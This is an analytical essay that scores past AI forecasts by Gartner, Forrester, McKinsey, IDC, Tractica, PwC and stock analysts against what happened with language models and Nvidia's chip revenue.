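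Digital Insurance's *10 predictions on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes a 2017 Gartner warning, given without a percentage, that through 2020 AI would create "counterfeit reality, or fake content" faster than it could detect it. The analysts did anticipate machine-made content here, but more as a source of distrust than as a product. They were right about the direction, though the timing is hard to judge.

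### The turn to small data

In May 2021, Gartner (2021) first forecast that 70% of organisations would shift to "small and wide" data by 2025, a forecast it later attached to its 2021 AI chart. Wide data meant combining many kinds of source, including text, images, temperature and smell. The argument was sensible enough at the time, because the pandemic had changed how people shopped and travelled, so models trained on 2019 records were failing. Gartner's Jim Hare also thought companies relied too much on "data hungry deep learning approaches". Gartner's suggested uses included demand forecasting in retail and fraud detection.

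For companies training their own forecasting models, this may have been good advice, even though LLM developers were going the other way.

The wording makes the prediction hard to judge. Gartner's examples of small-data techniques included self-supervised learning and few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples. LLMs depend on both, and OpenAI had titled its GPT-3 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. A company that dropped its own models and rented GPT-4 could therefore count as fulfilling the prediction. When Gartner repeated the claim that September, it mentioned transformers, the network design behind LLMs, once, under efficient use of resources.

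Gartner's emphasis has since changed. At its data conference in March 2026, Gartner (2026) listed "AI on Steroids" as its first future AI trend, defined as "Scalable AI that benefits from massive compute power".

### Ten percent of all data

Gartner's (2021) October trends release opened with generative AI, which Gartner described as one of the "most visible and powerful AI techniques coming to market". Gartner listed software code, drug development and targeted marketing as uses, and scams, fraud and political disinformation as misuses. Putting code first was an improvement on that summer's charts. Gartner also predicted that generative AI would account for 10% of all data produced by 2025, "up from less than 1% today".

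This prediction gives a starting figure but doesn't define "data". If data is measured in bytes, text hardly matters, because a novel takes up roughly a megabyte and an hour of high-definition video about three gigabytes, as much as three thousand novels. LLMs could write every office document in the world without changing the total much, and whether the prediction came true would depend on AI-made video and on how much footage security cameras record. If data is counted in documents, Graphite's figures suggest that the AI-generated share of web articles passed 10% in 2023.

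Gartner doesn't seem to have measured the AI-generated share of data again. The Hindu reported that the firm's *Market Databook 2024* repeated the forecast and its baseline, "up from less than 1% today", even though ChatGPT had come out since the original forecast. In January 2026, after the forecast's deadline had passed, Gartner (2026) warned clients that AI-generated data was becoming "pervasive and indistinguishable from human-created data". If that is right, the 10% forecast can't be checked, because nobody can tell which data AI generated.

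### Two trend lists a year apart

On 17 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT's release, Gartner (2022) published its trends for 2023, which no longer included generative AI. The table gives both lists in the order of the press releases.

| Trends for 2022 (October 2021) | Trends for 2023 (October 2022) |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | Sustainability |
| Data fabric | Metaverse |
| Distributed enterprise | Superapps |
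| Cloud-native platforms | Adaptive AI |
| Autonomic systems | Digital immune system |
| Decision intelligence | Applied observability |
| Composable applications | AI trust, risk and security management |
| Hyperautomation | Industry cloud platforms |
| Privacy-enhancing computation | Platform engineering |
| Cybersecurity mesh | Wireless value realisation |
| AI engineering | |
| Total experience | |

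The order of the trends probably means little, so generative AI did not necessarily fall from first place when it dropped off the list. *Gartner Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2023* (Groombridge, 2022) numbers the same ten trends with the digital immune system (a set of testing and repair methods for keeping software running) first and sustainability tenth. *How Well Did Gartner's Predictions Actually Age?* follows Groombridge's order for 2023 and puts generative AI last of twelve for 2022. The October 2021 list therefore names the technology clearly, but is weak evidence that Gartner ranked it above the other eleven.

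Generative AI's disappearance from the 2023 list is harder to explain away. None of the twelve names from the previous list returned in 2022, so Gartner may simply choose new trends each year, which would explain the omission. But Gartner presented both lists as trends that would drive disruption "over the next five to 10 years", and a trend on that scale should last more than a year. Groombridge gave a shorter horizon for the 2023 list, the coming three years, and on that horizon leaving out generative AI was the biggest error in either list.

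The trends that replaced it make the error more serious. The 2023 list came with a forecast that by 2027 more than 40% of large organisations would use a mix of Web3, augmented reality and digital twins (virtual copies of real objects) in metaverse projects meant to raise revenue. Gartner also predicted that by 2027 more than half the world's population, over four billion people, would use several superapps (single apps that host many smaller ones) every day. The deadline is still a year off, but it is hard to see how the superapp prediction could come true.

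Three of the ten trends concerned AI or used it heavily. One was adaptive AI, meaning systems that keep retraining on new data after they go into service. ChatGPT's parameters stayed fixed between releases, so a client who followed this advice would have been looking for a different kind of product. Another trend, AI trust, risk and security management, proved much more relevant, since reliability and data leaks became two of the main worries about LLMs in companies.

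The dated predictions Gartner (2022) released the next day did not mention language models either. It predicted that virtual offices would account for 30% of the growth in companies' metaverse spending through 2027, and that social media would move towards identity systems built on Web3. By 2025, it expected 37% of customers to try having a virtual assistant deal with customer service for them, for instance by waiting on hold. Gartner came closer with its warning that AI's growing need for data, computing and power could take up to 3.5% of the world's electricity by 2030. Seventeen months earlier, it had expected AI to need less data.

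### Forrester and the software vendors

Forrester's AI forecasts for 2022, published in autumn 2021, did not mention language models. In Forrester's *Predictions 2022*, "creative AI" meant systems that would win dozens of patents, a prediction based on one that South Africa had just granted for an invention by an AI program. The report listed AI-driven coding among several "waves" that would need "a while" to develop. InformationWeek's *AI, Automation Predictions for 2022* lists two more predictions from the same report: 15% of companies outside technology would put design and testing staff on their AI teams, and 3D computer vision would make the "enterprise metaverse" real in more than five deployments. Forrester did expect the consumer metaverse bubble to burst in 2022, a more cautious view than Gartner took a year later.

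Forrester's *Predictions 2023* came out in autumn 2022, also before ChatGPT, and is the best forecast by an analyst firm in this group. Forrester named large language models as a reason for progress in "TuringBots", its term for AI that writes code, and predicted that TuringBots would write 10% of the world's code and tests in 2023. It also predicted that 10% of Fortune 500 companies would generate content with AI tools. Forrester analyst Rowan Curran told VentureBeat that the team had cut 15 to 20 ideas to five it thought likely and could support with evidence.

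Forrester's prediction clearly passes on naming and does well on timing. Its size is less impressive, because 10% of the Fortune 500 is only fifty companies, and some of them were presumably using such tools already. Forrester also published its AI predictions as a separate set, so they don't show whether it would have told a client to spend on language models first.

Some vendors were earlier. BigDATAwire's *10 NLP Predictions for 2022* (January 2022) collected forecasts about natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Natalia Vassilieva of Cerebras, which makes chips for training very large models, expected companies to keep competing to build larger models and thought the most interesting result might be a model that could answer any question. Vassilieva also expected companies to want to train such models further on their own data and to need cheaper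 ways to run them. This fairly describes what companies were working on in 2023. Michael Krause of Beyond Limits hoped that GPT-4 would bring articles "indistinguishable from human writing", but warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to time.

Three executives from Lexalytics and its parent company predicted that in 2022 someone would announce the first language model costing $100 million to train. They were nearly right. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that year and released it in March 2023, and Altman later said it had cost more than that. But they wrongly expected that "the commercial use case will be limited", because larger models cost more to run. Jeff Gallino of CallMiner, which sells software for analysing customer calls, thought AI would lose "some of its shine" in 2022, and gave chatbots as the example. That was a reasonable view of the chatbots of the day, and it held up until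 OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Each forecast suited its author's products. The chip maker expected giant models, while the companies with more modest products expected limits. A reader in January 2022 would have had little way to tell the good predictions from the others, including one that employees would soon have digital avatars "with superhuman skills".

### Why most of the percentages cannot be scored

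Some of these predictions can't be judged because they have no starting figure. "20 percent of business content" could mean a large change or none, depending on the figure in 2015. Gartner sometimes gave a starting figure. For example, Gartner (2018) predicted that 25% of customer service operations would use chatbots or virtual assistants by 2020, up from less than 2% in 2017. But in the same talk, an analyst said that more than half of organisations had already invested in virtual assistants for customer service. Both figures can be true only if "use" meant something much stricter than investment, and outsiders don't know what definition Gartner used.

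Other predictions were so broad that they could hardly fail. Gartner, for example, expected 72% of customer interactions by 2022 to involve "emerging technologies" such as machine learning, chatbots and mobile messaging, up from 11% in 2017. Because mobile messaging was included, a customer texting a human clerk would seem to count.

Some predictions were impossible to test with a survey. Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2020, "80 percent of AI projects will remain alchemy, run by wizards". This is a joke about companies that depend on a few gifted specialists, but the percentage makes it sound like a measurement.

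Some predictions were specific enough to check. In 2016 Gartner predicted that a blockchain-based business would be worth $10 billion by 2022. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, easily passed that value when it went public in 2021. But Gartner had been writing about shared ledgers that would cut the cost of transactions, so the prediction came true through a somewhat different business than the one it described.

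A firm could make up for vague wording by publishing scores for its past predictions. IT World Canada reported in 2016 that Gartner rated its accuracy since 2010 at 78%, and Plummer used the same figure on stage. Neither that report nor CMO's listed the predictions behind the figure or the rule for calling one correct. In its *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, Nucleus Research claims 94.2% accuracy over 120 predictions in twelve years, or about seven misses, and complains that it has never seen a track record from Gartner, IDC or Forrester. A hit rate is hard to interpret without the list behind it, since a firm can raise its rate by making safer predictions.

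Forrester publishes reviews of its predictions, which most firms do not, but it chooses which ones to discuss and gives no overall rate. Its October 2022 review of its "biggest hits and misses" covered seven predictions, none of them about AI. In the following year's review, *Were Our Predictions For 2023 Correct?*, Forrester counted the Fortune 500 content prediction as a hit and wrote, "We blew this one out of the water". Its evidence was a survey in which 52% of enterprises had a company-wide strategy for generative AI. The prediction was almost certainly right, but the survey was not of the Fortune 500, and having a strategy is not the same as producing content. The review did not include the TuringBots prediction.

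Forrester's grading also changed from year to year. In 2022 it marked a prediction about marketing metrics as a miss because the change was "directionally correct" but too slow. It predicted for 2023 that three times as many marketing chiefs would make customer health a priority, and called this a hit although the share whose dashboards included a customer health score rose only about one and a half times, from 11% to 17%. Forrester also credited ChatGPT with boosting the successful content prediction and used it to excuse a failed one about mergers among customer-service software companies. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* follows the same format, with four hits, two misses and no total.

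With its predictions for 2024, Gartner told clients to use them as "planning assumptions", to watch for early signs that one is becoming more or less likely, and to expect the longer-range ones to come true less often. That is good advice for using any forecast, but clients also need some idea of how often such assumptions fail, and for that they would need the list of predictions behind the 78% figure.

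## McKinsey's timetable for machines that understand language

In January 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, published *A Future That Works*, a report on how much of the world's work machines could do, and by when. Its calculations relied on estimates of the year in which machines would understand ordinary language as well as a typical worker. In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out, McKinsey repeated the analysis with the same method. Because McKinsey answered the same question twice, its estimates can be compared directly, unlike Gartner's changing lists.

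### How the estimate worked

McKinsey's researchers split about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities, rather than asking experts when machines would replace lawyers or teachers, because most jobs mix things a machine might do with things it can't. A college teacher of English literature, for example, sets tests, marks essays and leads class discussions. In an interview McKinsey published about the 2023 report, its author Michael Chui said that each occupation has 20 or 30 activities, many of them shared with other occupations.

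The researchers then matched each activity to the human capabilities it requires, from a list of 18 that included fine motor skills, sensing emotion, logical reasoning, and understanding and generating natural language (the language people speak and write). They also judged how good a worker has to be at each one. A machine reaches the median level when it does as well as the worker in the middle of the range, and the top quartile when it outperforms three workers in four.

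McKinsey counted an activity as technically automatable if existing technology already had every capability it needed. In 2017 such activities took up about half of all working time. For the other activities, McKinsey relied on experts, who estimated when technology would reach each level of each capability. It then treated an activity as automatable from the date when the last of its required capabilities was expected to be available.

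Suppose a clerk at an insurance company reads a customer's letter, decides whether the policy covers the damage and writes a reply. A machine would need language understanding, logical reasoning and language generation to do the same. On McKinsey's 2017 dates, machines would reason well enough in about 2043 and understand the letter in about 2055, so they could not do the whole task until about 2055. On its 2023 dates, the last of the three capabilities arrives in about 2025, thirty years earlier.

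Because offices do not adopt a technology as soon as it works in a laboratory, McKinsey added time for companies to build working products, for those products to become cheaper than wages (which takes longer in India or Mexico than in richer countries) and for their use to spread. This led to a second forecast in 2017, that half of the time people spent on work activities would be automated at some point between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. The original report rounded the date to 2055, up to twenty years earlier or later.

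### The two timetables

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* contains the revised estimates. A companion page of charts gives approximate old and new dates for 11 of the capabilities. Each date is an estimate of when technology would reach median human performance on tasks that people do at work.

| Forecast | Made in 2017 | Made in 2023 | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language understanding | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
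| Natural-language understanding, earliest date | 2027 | 2023 | 4 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
| Generating novel patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 | 3 |
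| Natural-language generation, presenting output, sensory perception | no date given | no change | 0 |
| Half of work activities automated, midpoint (range) | 2053 (2035–2070) | 2045 (2030–2060) | 8 |

The single years are approximate, and McKinsey does not make clear whether each one marks the middle or the end of the experts' range. This affects the size of the largest revision, which was for language understanding. The 2017 range began in 2027. If it ended around 2055, its middle was about 2041. The middle of the new range (2023 to 2025) is 2024, so the revision is 17 years when measured between the middles and 30 when measured between the ends. Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in Deseret News that the top-quartile dates for language, creativity and several social skills had moved by 20 to 25 years. McKinsey's text above the chart mentions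 cases of 40. The error was therefore large or very large, depending on which point in the range one measures.

The 2017 estimates also got the order wrong. Language understanding had the latest date of any dated capability in the table, behind creativity and even social and emotional reasoning. In the 2023 estimates it came years ahead of every social and emotional skill. The 2017 estimates clearly fail the ranking test, and the wrong order probably would have misled clients more than the dates did. Anyone who used the 2017 figures to decide which staff would be affected last would have picked the people who read, advise and manage. In 2023 McKinsey estimated that machines could do 49% of the work of managing and developing people, up from its earlier estimate of 16%. Its estimates rose by 39 percentage points for education and training jobs, 30 for business and legal professionals, and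 four for builders.

McKinsey's date for language generation stayed the same even though ChatGPT is famous for writing, probably because the experts had already rated machines at or near median human performance in 2017. The template engines of the time could produce correct, readable sentences, which was enough to count as writing under a narrow definition. Because McKinsey rated understanding separately, it could record writing as nearly solved and understanding as almost forty years away.

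### How the dates compare with actual models

McKinsey estimated in 2017 that a machine might understand language as well as the median worker in 2027 at the earliest. As of December 2026, that year has not yet begun.

Models were probably at that level by 2023, at least on many tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated American bar exam. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that this overstated its performance, and put it below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Even the essay score is close to the median for a group made up of law graduates. Arthur D. Little judged generative models to be on a par with or above the median human in language understanding, inference and summarising, but this is weaker evidence because the consultancy, like McKinsey, sells advice about AI.

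Experts in the field were surprised. A few months after ChatGPT's release, the neural network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski wrote that something was happening that was "not expected even a few years ago", as quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

Language models may not really understand anything, but that doesn't make the 2017 dates right, because McKinsey was asking how well machines perform the language tasks in people's jobs, which a model can do without deeper understanding. A better objection to calling the forecast a miss is that the models of 2023 were uneven. They could summarise a long contract in seconds and then cite a clause that wasn't in it, which a median clerk would rarely do. When McKinsey had 40 of its own developers try generative AI tools, they wrote new code in 35% to 45% less time but saved less than 10% of their time on highly complex tasks. Someone who insists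 on reliability could reasonably date median performance to 2024 or 2025 rather than 2023. By late 2026 it is hard to name an ordinary office reading task on which the best models do worse than the median worker, so the 2017 range missed even by this stricter standard.

The 2023 dates have held up better for language than for some other capabilities. McKinsey's revised chart has machines reaching the median in creativity and logical reasoning around 2023, the year of the report. But McKinsey's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for business readers, describes generative AI as still short of human level in both. The two can be partly reconciled because the chart covers only tasks at work, while the explainer is about matching human thought in general and requires machines to absorb books and articles with "full comprehension". Still, a client who read both would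 have had trouble telling whether McKinsey thought machines could reason.

### Why the first timetable was so late

McKinsey attributes the faster timetable largely to generative AI's improved ability to understand natural language. That explains why the dates changed, but not why the experts in 2017 expected language understanding to take so long.

*A Future That Works* came out five months before Google researchers published the transformer design, so the experts behind its forecast had little to go on. Experts who see no path to a capability have nothing to extrapolate from, and when they give a date decades away, they may only mean that they know of no method that would work. McKinsey used that date in its model as if it were a measurement, and applied it to every activity that involved reading. Not everyone was so pessimistic. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI researchers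 surveyed at about the same time gave a median estimate of 2023 for machines translating as well as a fluent amateur. Translation is a narrower skill than understanding language at work, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable, but a thirty-year gap is hard to explain by the wording alone.

Judging the capabilities one at a time made the problem worse. Eight of the 11 capabilities moved earlier, three stayed where they were and none moved later. If eight independent errors were each as likely to fall on one side as on the other, all eight would turn out too late only once in 256 tries. So the errors probably had a common cause, and the obvious candidate is that a single kind of system, trained on a huge amount of text, improved at understanding, reasoning and creative work at the same time. A forecast built from separate dates for separate skills has no place for such an event. (Part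 of the common cause may also have been the mood of early 2023, when experts had just seen ChatGPT and may have overcorrected.)

In 2023 McKinsey reused its method, which Chui described as "established in 2017". This makes the two sets of dates comparable, but it also means that the next general advance could make the new timetable wrong in the same way.

McKinsey's ranges were wide enough that they should have protected it from this kind of surprise. The one for automating half of work activities covered 35 years, but the range for language understanding began too late. McKinsey also presents its ranges as early and late scenarios without attaching probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the experts gave an arrival before 2027 a one-in-ten chance, which would make the miss forgivable, or thought it nearly impossible.

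Although its previous dates had proved far off, McKinsey reported that the gap between its early and late dates had shrunk since 2017, and took this as a sign of "greater confidence". Some of the narrowing makes sense, because uncertainty about when something will happen disappears once it has happened. For the capabilities still to come, such as social and emotional reasoning, it is less clear what the experts had learned that justified more confidence.

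### The work that was waiting for language

One part of McKinsey's early work holds up well. In 2015 McKinsey Quarterly estimated that existing technology could automate 45% of work activities, and that machines with a median-level understanding of natural language could automate another 13% of those in the US economy. McKinsey's next estimate for existing technology, in 2017, was 50%. Adding 13 points gives 63%, which is within the 60% to 70% that McKinsey calculated in 2023, when it judged that such machines had more or less arrived.

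The two figures agree partly because they come from the same kind of model. Nobody had measured how much work machines had actually taken over. The 2023 figure also covers 47 countries and includes improvements in capabilities other than language. But McKinsey had correctly identified language as the main obstacle to automation, and had a plausible estimate of how much work could be automated once machines understood it. A client in 2017 could have used McKinsey's numbers to make a useful estimate of what would happen if machines learned to read thirty years early, though the published timetable gave clients no reason to do so.

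The date for automating half of work moved by about eight years, compared with about thirty for the language date. Much of the wait in the automation forecast is time for building products, getting their cost below wages and persuading companies to change, and better language models didn't speed up any of these. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on companies as on machines, and the experts' error about language had only a limited effect on it. It is also a forecast about work activities, which people easily mistake for jobs. Fortune (2023) quoted Alexander Sukharevsky of QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, who expected AI to "augment what we have today" by removing routine tasks from most jobs.

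In November 2025 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that existing technology could automate about 57% of working hours in the United States. This is lower than its 2023 estimate of 60% to 70%, but the earlier figure covered 47 countries, so the difference isn't evidence that McKinsey had become less optimistic.

The adoption forecast will take much longer to test. Its revised range runs from 2030 to 2060, so it would not yet be wrong if people were still doing more than half of today's work activities in 2059.

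## Forecasts of AI market size and chip sales

The Hype Cycle charts and McKinsey's timetable are little help with the fourth test, size. Other forecasters published little except estimates of size. Four of their totals, from 2016 to 2018, became some of the most quoted numbers about AI, and each measured something different.

IDC, a market-research firm, counts what customers spend on software, hardware and services. Its *Worldwide Cognitive Systems and Artificial Intelligence Revenues Forecast to Surge* (October 2016) predicted that spending would grow nearly sixfold in four years. Tractica, a smaller firm covering new technologies, counted only revenue from AI software in *Artificial Intelligence Software Revenue to Reach $59.8 Billion Worldwide by 2025* (May 2017). It defined AI loosely, as any information system "inspired by a biological system". Gartner (2018) estimated "business value",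 the benefit to companies that use AI from extra sales, lower costs or happier customers. The accounting and consulting firm PwC estimated in *Sizing the prize* (2017) how much larger the world economy would be in 2030 because of AI.

| Forecast | What it counts | Starting point | Forecast total | Expected to lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, October 2016 | Customers' spending | $8.0 billion in 2016 | Over $47 billion in 2020 | Customer service, quality management, medical diagnosis, fraud analysis |
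| Tractica, May 2017 | AI software revenue | $1.4 billion in 2016 | $59.8 billion in 2025 | Advertising, finance, healthcare, consumer, aerospace |
| PwC, June 2017 | Addition to world GDP | A world economy without AI's effects | Up to $15.7 trillion in 2030 | Healthcare, cars, financial services |
| Gartner, April 2018 | Benefit to companies using AI | $692 billion in 2017 | $3.9 trillion in 2022 | Decision support, virtual agents |

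PwC's total is more than 300 times IDC's, but the two are compatible because a company can gain a lot from something it spends little on. Only the first two rows describe amounts that someone could in principle add up from invoices.

### Totals that nobody can check

Outsiders cannot check Gartner's forecast of $3.9 trillion in AI-derived business value for 2022, because no company reports this value and Gartner's definition includes "positive or negative effects on indirect cost". The total looks high in a rough comparison with spending. Gartner (2021) expected companies to spend $62.5 billion on AI software in 2022, which implies about $63 of value for every dollar spent on software. Companies also paid for hardware and staff, which lowers the ratio, but probably not enough to make it believable.

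Gartner's next estimate was about twice what its first implied. In its 2018 forecast, Gartner expected "decision support/augmentation", AI that helps people decide, to make up 44% of the value by 2022. Applied to its total for 2021, that share comes to about $1.5 trillion. Sixteen months later, Gartner (2019) forecast that "AI augmentation" alone would create $2.9 trillion of value in 2021, and defined it as a partnership between people and AI that improves learning, decisions and "new experiences". Either Gartner's analysts had become more optimistic or they were counting more things. Gartner also expected augmentation to save 6.2 billion hours of work, which comes to about $470 of value per hour if all the value came from saved time.

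PwC's forecast will be no easier to check in 2030, because doing so would require comparing the real economy with one in which AI had no effect. In a February 2018 technical report, PwC explained that its economists had estimated how AI would affect productivity and product quality, then fed the estimates into a model of the world economy. They attributed $6.6 trillion of the total to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to people buying more as products improved.

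PwC estimated in 2017 that AI would make world GDP up to 14% higher in 2030. In 2025, after the release of ChatGPT, it estimated a gain of about 15 percentage points by 2035, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Adoption May Boost Global GDP by 15 Percentage Points by 2035*. PwC had changed its method, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but it is odd that the estimate made after LLMs arrived is almost the same size and for a date five years later.

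### IDC's several markets

IDC's 2016 forecast of AI spending in 2020 was very close to the firm's own later figure. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Is Expected to Double in Four Years* (2020) put that year's spending at $50.1 billion, about 6% above the forecast. The next forecast was less accurate. IDC's *Worldwide spending on cognitive and artificial intelligence systems* (2018) forecast $77.6 billion for 2022, but by September 2022 the firm was estimating nearly $118 billion, about 50% more.

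These numbers all come from IDC's Spending Guide. IDC also sells other, far larger counts of the AI market. The Spending Guide includes only "AI-centric" applications, which IDC defines as those that would stop working without their AI component. IDC's AI Tracker also includes ordinary software with some AI in it. A speech transcription program would belong in both, while a customer database that uses AI to suggest whom to phone next would belong only in the Tracker.

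On 12 September 2022, IDC published two different totals for AI spending in 2022. *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Will Pass $300 Billion by 2026* (2022) gives nearly $118 billion, while *Artificial Intelligence Spending Grew 20.7% Worldwide in 2021* (2022) gives nearly $450 billion. Journalists could correctly quote either figure as IDC's estimate of the AI market.

The same thing had happened in 2020 with a third count, reported in ICTbusiness' *IDC Forecasts Strong Growth for AI Market in 2020* (2020). In February 2021 IDC published an even larger count. The 2020 figure below follows from the 2021 figure and growth rate that IDC gave then.

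| IDC's count | Size in 2020 | Forecast for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending Guide, August 2020 | $50.1 billion | Over $110 billion |
| AI market, 2020 | $156.5 billion | Over $300 billion |
| AI Tracker, February 2021 | About $281 billion | $554.3 billion |

In the September 2022 Tracker, the implied size of the 2020 market rose to about $318 billion. Within roughly two years, IDC had given four estimates of that market's size, the largest more than six times the smallest.

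In 2024 IDC projected that organisations would spend $235 billion on AI that year. The first forecast in the table was less than half that figure, the second was at least a quarter above it and the third was more than double. Only the first is a fair comparison, because it came from the Spending Guide and the $235 billion comes from that guide's successor. IDC's forecast was therefore much too low, though comparing the $235 billion with the $554.3 billion forecast would wrongly suggest that the firm had greatly overestimated spending.

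IDC's forecast was much too low. Growth from $50.1 billion to $110 billion in four years works out to about 22% a year, while growth to $235 billion over the same period works out to about 47% a year.

Generative AI, which includes LLMs, accounts for only roughly a third of the shortfall. IDC attributed 17.2% of the 2024 total to it, or about $40 billion, which leaves about $195 billion, still far above the forecast. Some of the rest is presumably other kinds of AI growing faster than IDC expected, and some is a change in what IDC counted, since it described the 2024 edition as having "expanded technology coverage" and modernised use cases. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

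IDC was also wrong about what customers would buy. In 2020 it expected software to grow fastest and hardware to take less than a third of that year's spending. IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $200Bn USD Mark* (2025) reports that organisations spent $47.4 billion on computing and storage hardware for AI in the first half of 2024, 97% more than a year earlier and nearly as much as IDC had counted for the entire AI market in all of 2020.

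### Tractica's moving past

Tractica repeatedly raised its forecast of worldwide AI software revenue in 2025. Its May 2017 forecast of $59.8 billion was already higher than one from 2016. Tractica's *Artificial Intelligence Software Market Reach $89.8 Billion Annual Worldwide Revenue by 2025*, published in December 2017, raised the May figure by half. In January 2020, Tractica's *Artificial Intelligence Software Market to Reach $126.0 Billion in Annual Worldwide Revenue* gave a forecast more than double the May 2017 figure.

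Tractica's forecasts rose partly because it revised its estimate of the existing market. It credited the December 2017 increase to a better outlook for particular uses of AI, but since May it had also raised its estimate of 2016 revenue from $1.4 billion to $3.2 billion. Measured from these 2016 estimates, the growth it forecast fell from 52% a year in May to 45% in December. Tractica was also tracking more of the market, with 154 uses of AI in May 2017 and 333 in January 2020.

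Tractica then became part of Omdia, a larger research firm, which kept the forecast of $126.0 billion for 2025. Omdia (2024) projected that revenue from "predictive" AI, its name for the older kinds, would grow 14% a year to $136 billion in 2028, which implies about $92 billion in 2025. Generative AI would add roughly $20 billion on Omdia's growth rates, for a total of about $110 billion. By this estimate, the 2020 forecast was only about an eighth too high, which is a good result over five years if the definitions match and Omdia's figures for 2025 were right.

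Omdia's *AI software revenue to surge by a factor of 12 by 2025* (2020) forecast that speech recognition would be the largest single use in 2025, at $8.8 billion. Virtual assistants for customer service and marketing came next, followed by running computer networks, video surveillance, stock control, personalised tutoring and the reading of medical images. The list did not include generative AI, which, by Omdia's later numbers, was earning more than twice as much as speech recognition, the predicted leader.

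### Where language models were in the totals

None of these forecasts listed text generation among the leading uses. This is partly because of how IDC defined the market. In 2016, 2020 and 2022, it used the same words, "technologies that "analyze, organize, access, and provide advisory services" based on unstructured information. That definition describes software that reads, sorts or recommends, and hardly covers software that writes contracts or computer programs.

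In August 2020, three months after OpenAI published GPT-3, IDC listed customer service, sales recommendations, security threat detection and the automation of IT departments as the main uses of AI. Two years later, it kept the first two and replaced the others with fraud analysis and "program advisors". IDC's regional release *AI Spending Will Rise Over $46 Billion by 2026 in Asia/Pacific* (2022), published two months before ChatGPT, is a rare exception because it mentions pre-trained language models.

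Gartner's five largest categories of AI software for 2022 were knowledge management, virtual assistants, autonomous vehicles, the digital workplace and crowdsourced data. More than half of the money was in "Others", so Gartner may have had a line for text generation that it didn't publish. Tractica may also have included text generation among its 333 uses without publishing it. Tractica's *Artificial Intelligence Software Market to Reach $105.8 Billion in Annual Worldwide Revenue* (2018) mentioned generative methods as a source of fake images and video, one of that year's problems for the industry.

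IDC deserves some credit for ranking customer service at or near the top of its list of AI uses in 2016, 2020 and 2022, since companies now use LLMs for it. Because the forecasters sorted by use instead of by technique, they could be right about a use without knowing what would make it work. A supplier who built customer-service software on IDC's advice was in a sensible market. But a list of uses, like McKinsey's list of skills, has no row for one product that covers thirty of them. In 2018, Gartner's John-David Lovelock expected specialized products instead. He forecast that one of the biggest sources of value up to 2022 would be "niche solutions that address one need very well", from thousands of specialist suppliers, and he may have been right about those years. Gartner also expected growth in AI's value to flatten after 2020, as it does for a maturing technology.

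### Market forecasts in government strategies

Governments have quoted such totals to explain why they need an AI policy. Australia's *AI Action Plan* (2021) forecasts that AI will contribute more than A$20 trillion to the global economy by 2030, which is PwC's $15.7 trillion converted to Australian dollars and rounded down. India's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the government think tank NITI Aayog, relies on an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could add $957 billion to the Indian economy in 2035 and raise annual growth by 1.3 percentage points.

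Both governments chose estimates of economic benefit over estimates of spending. This is reasonable, since a finance ministry cares more about GDP than about software sales, but estimates of economic benefit are the hardest kind of forecast to check. They also do little to help a government decide between, say, funding university places and funding computers, because PwC and Accenture assumed broad adoption of AI without specifying which policy would bring it about. Both governments seem to have used the figures mainly to show that the subject is important.

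### Nvidia and the stock analysts

Estimates of Nvidia's revenue avoid most of these problems. Nvidia designs the chips on which developers train and run most LLMs. It reports its revenue every quarter, so there is no dispute about what counts. Analysts at banks and brokers publish estimates in advance, and data firms average them into a "consensus". Nvidia's financial years end in late January, so fiscal 2024 is roughly calendar 2023.

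Visible Alpha's *Nvidia Post-GTC (GPU Technology Conference) 2024* (2024) gives the analyst consensus on 1 January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release. This is the best baseline because few analysts are likely to have rebuilt their models in response to ChatGPT by then. They expected Nvidia's data-centre division, which sells the AI chips, to take in $113 billion over the four fiscal years 2024 to 2027. The division took in $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $115.2 billion in fiscal 2025, passing the forecast four-year total more than two years early.

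The turning point came on 24 May 2023, when NVIDIA (2023) reported revenue of $7.19 billion for the quarter to April, 13% lower than a year before, and forecast $11.00 billion for the next quarter. Analysts had expected $7.2 billion for that next quarter, according to Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q1 2024 earnings results beat EPS & revenue expectations*, so NVIDIA's forecast was more than 50% above theirs. Actual revenue was higher still, at $13.5 billion.

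Analysts then raised their estimates, though not by enough. Visible Alpha's *Nvidia (NVDA) Q3 2024 Earnings Preview* (2023) gives the consensus in mid-November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. Flaherty, *Nvidia looks to top $120bn in a bumper 2024*, and Fortune (2025) give the full-year results.

| Period | Date of consensus | Consensus | Result | Result above consensus by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
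| May to July 2023 | May 2023, before guidance | $7.2 billion | $13.5 billion | 88% |
| August to October 2023 | January 2023 | $7.7 billion | $18.1 billion | 135% |
| August to October 2023 | November 2023 | $16.2 billion | $18.1 billion | 12% |
| Fiscal 2024 | November 2023 | $55 billion | $60.9 billion | 11% |
| Fiscal 2025 | November 2023 | $84 billion | $130.5 billion | 55% |

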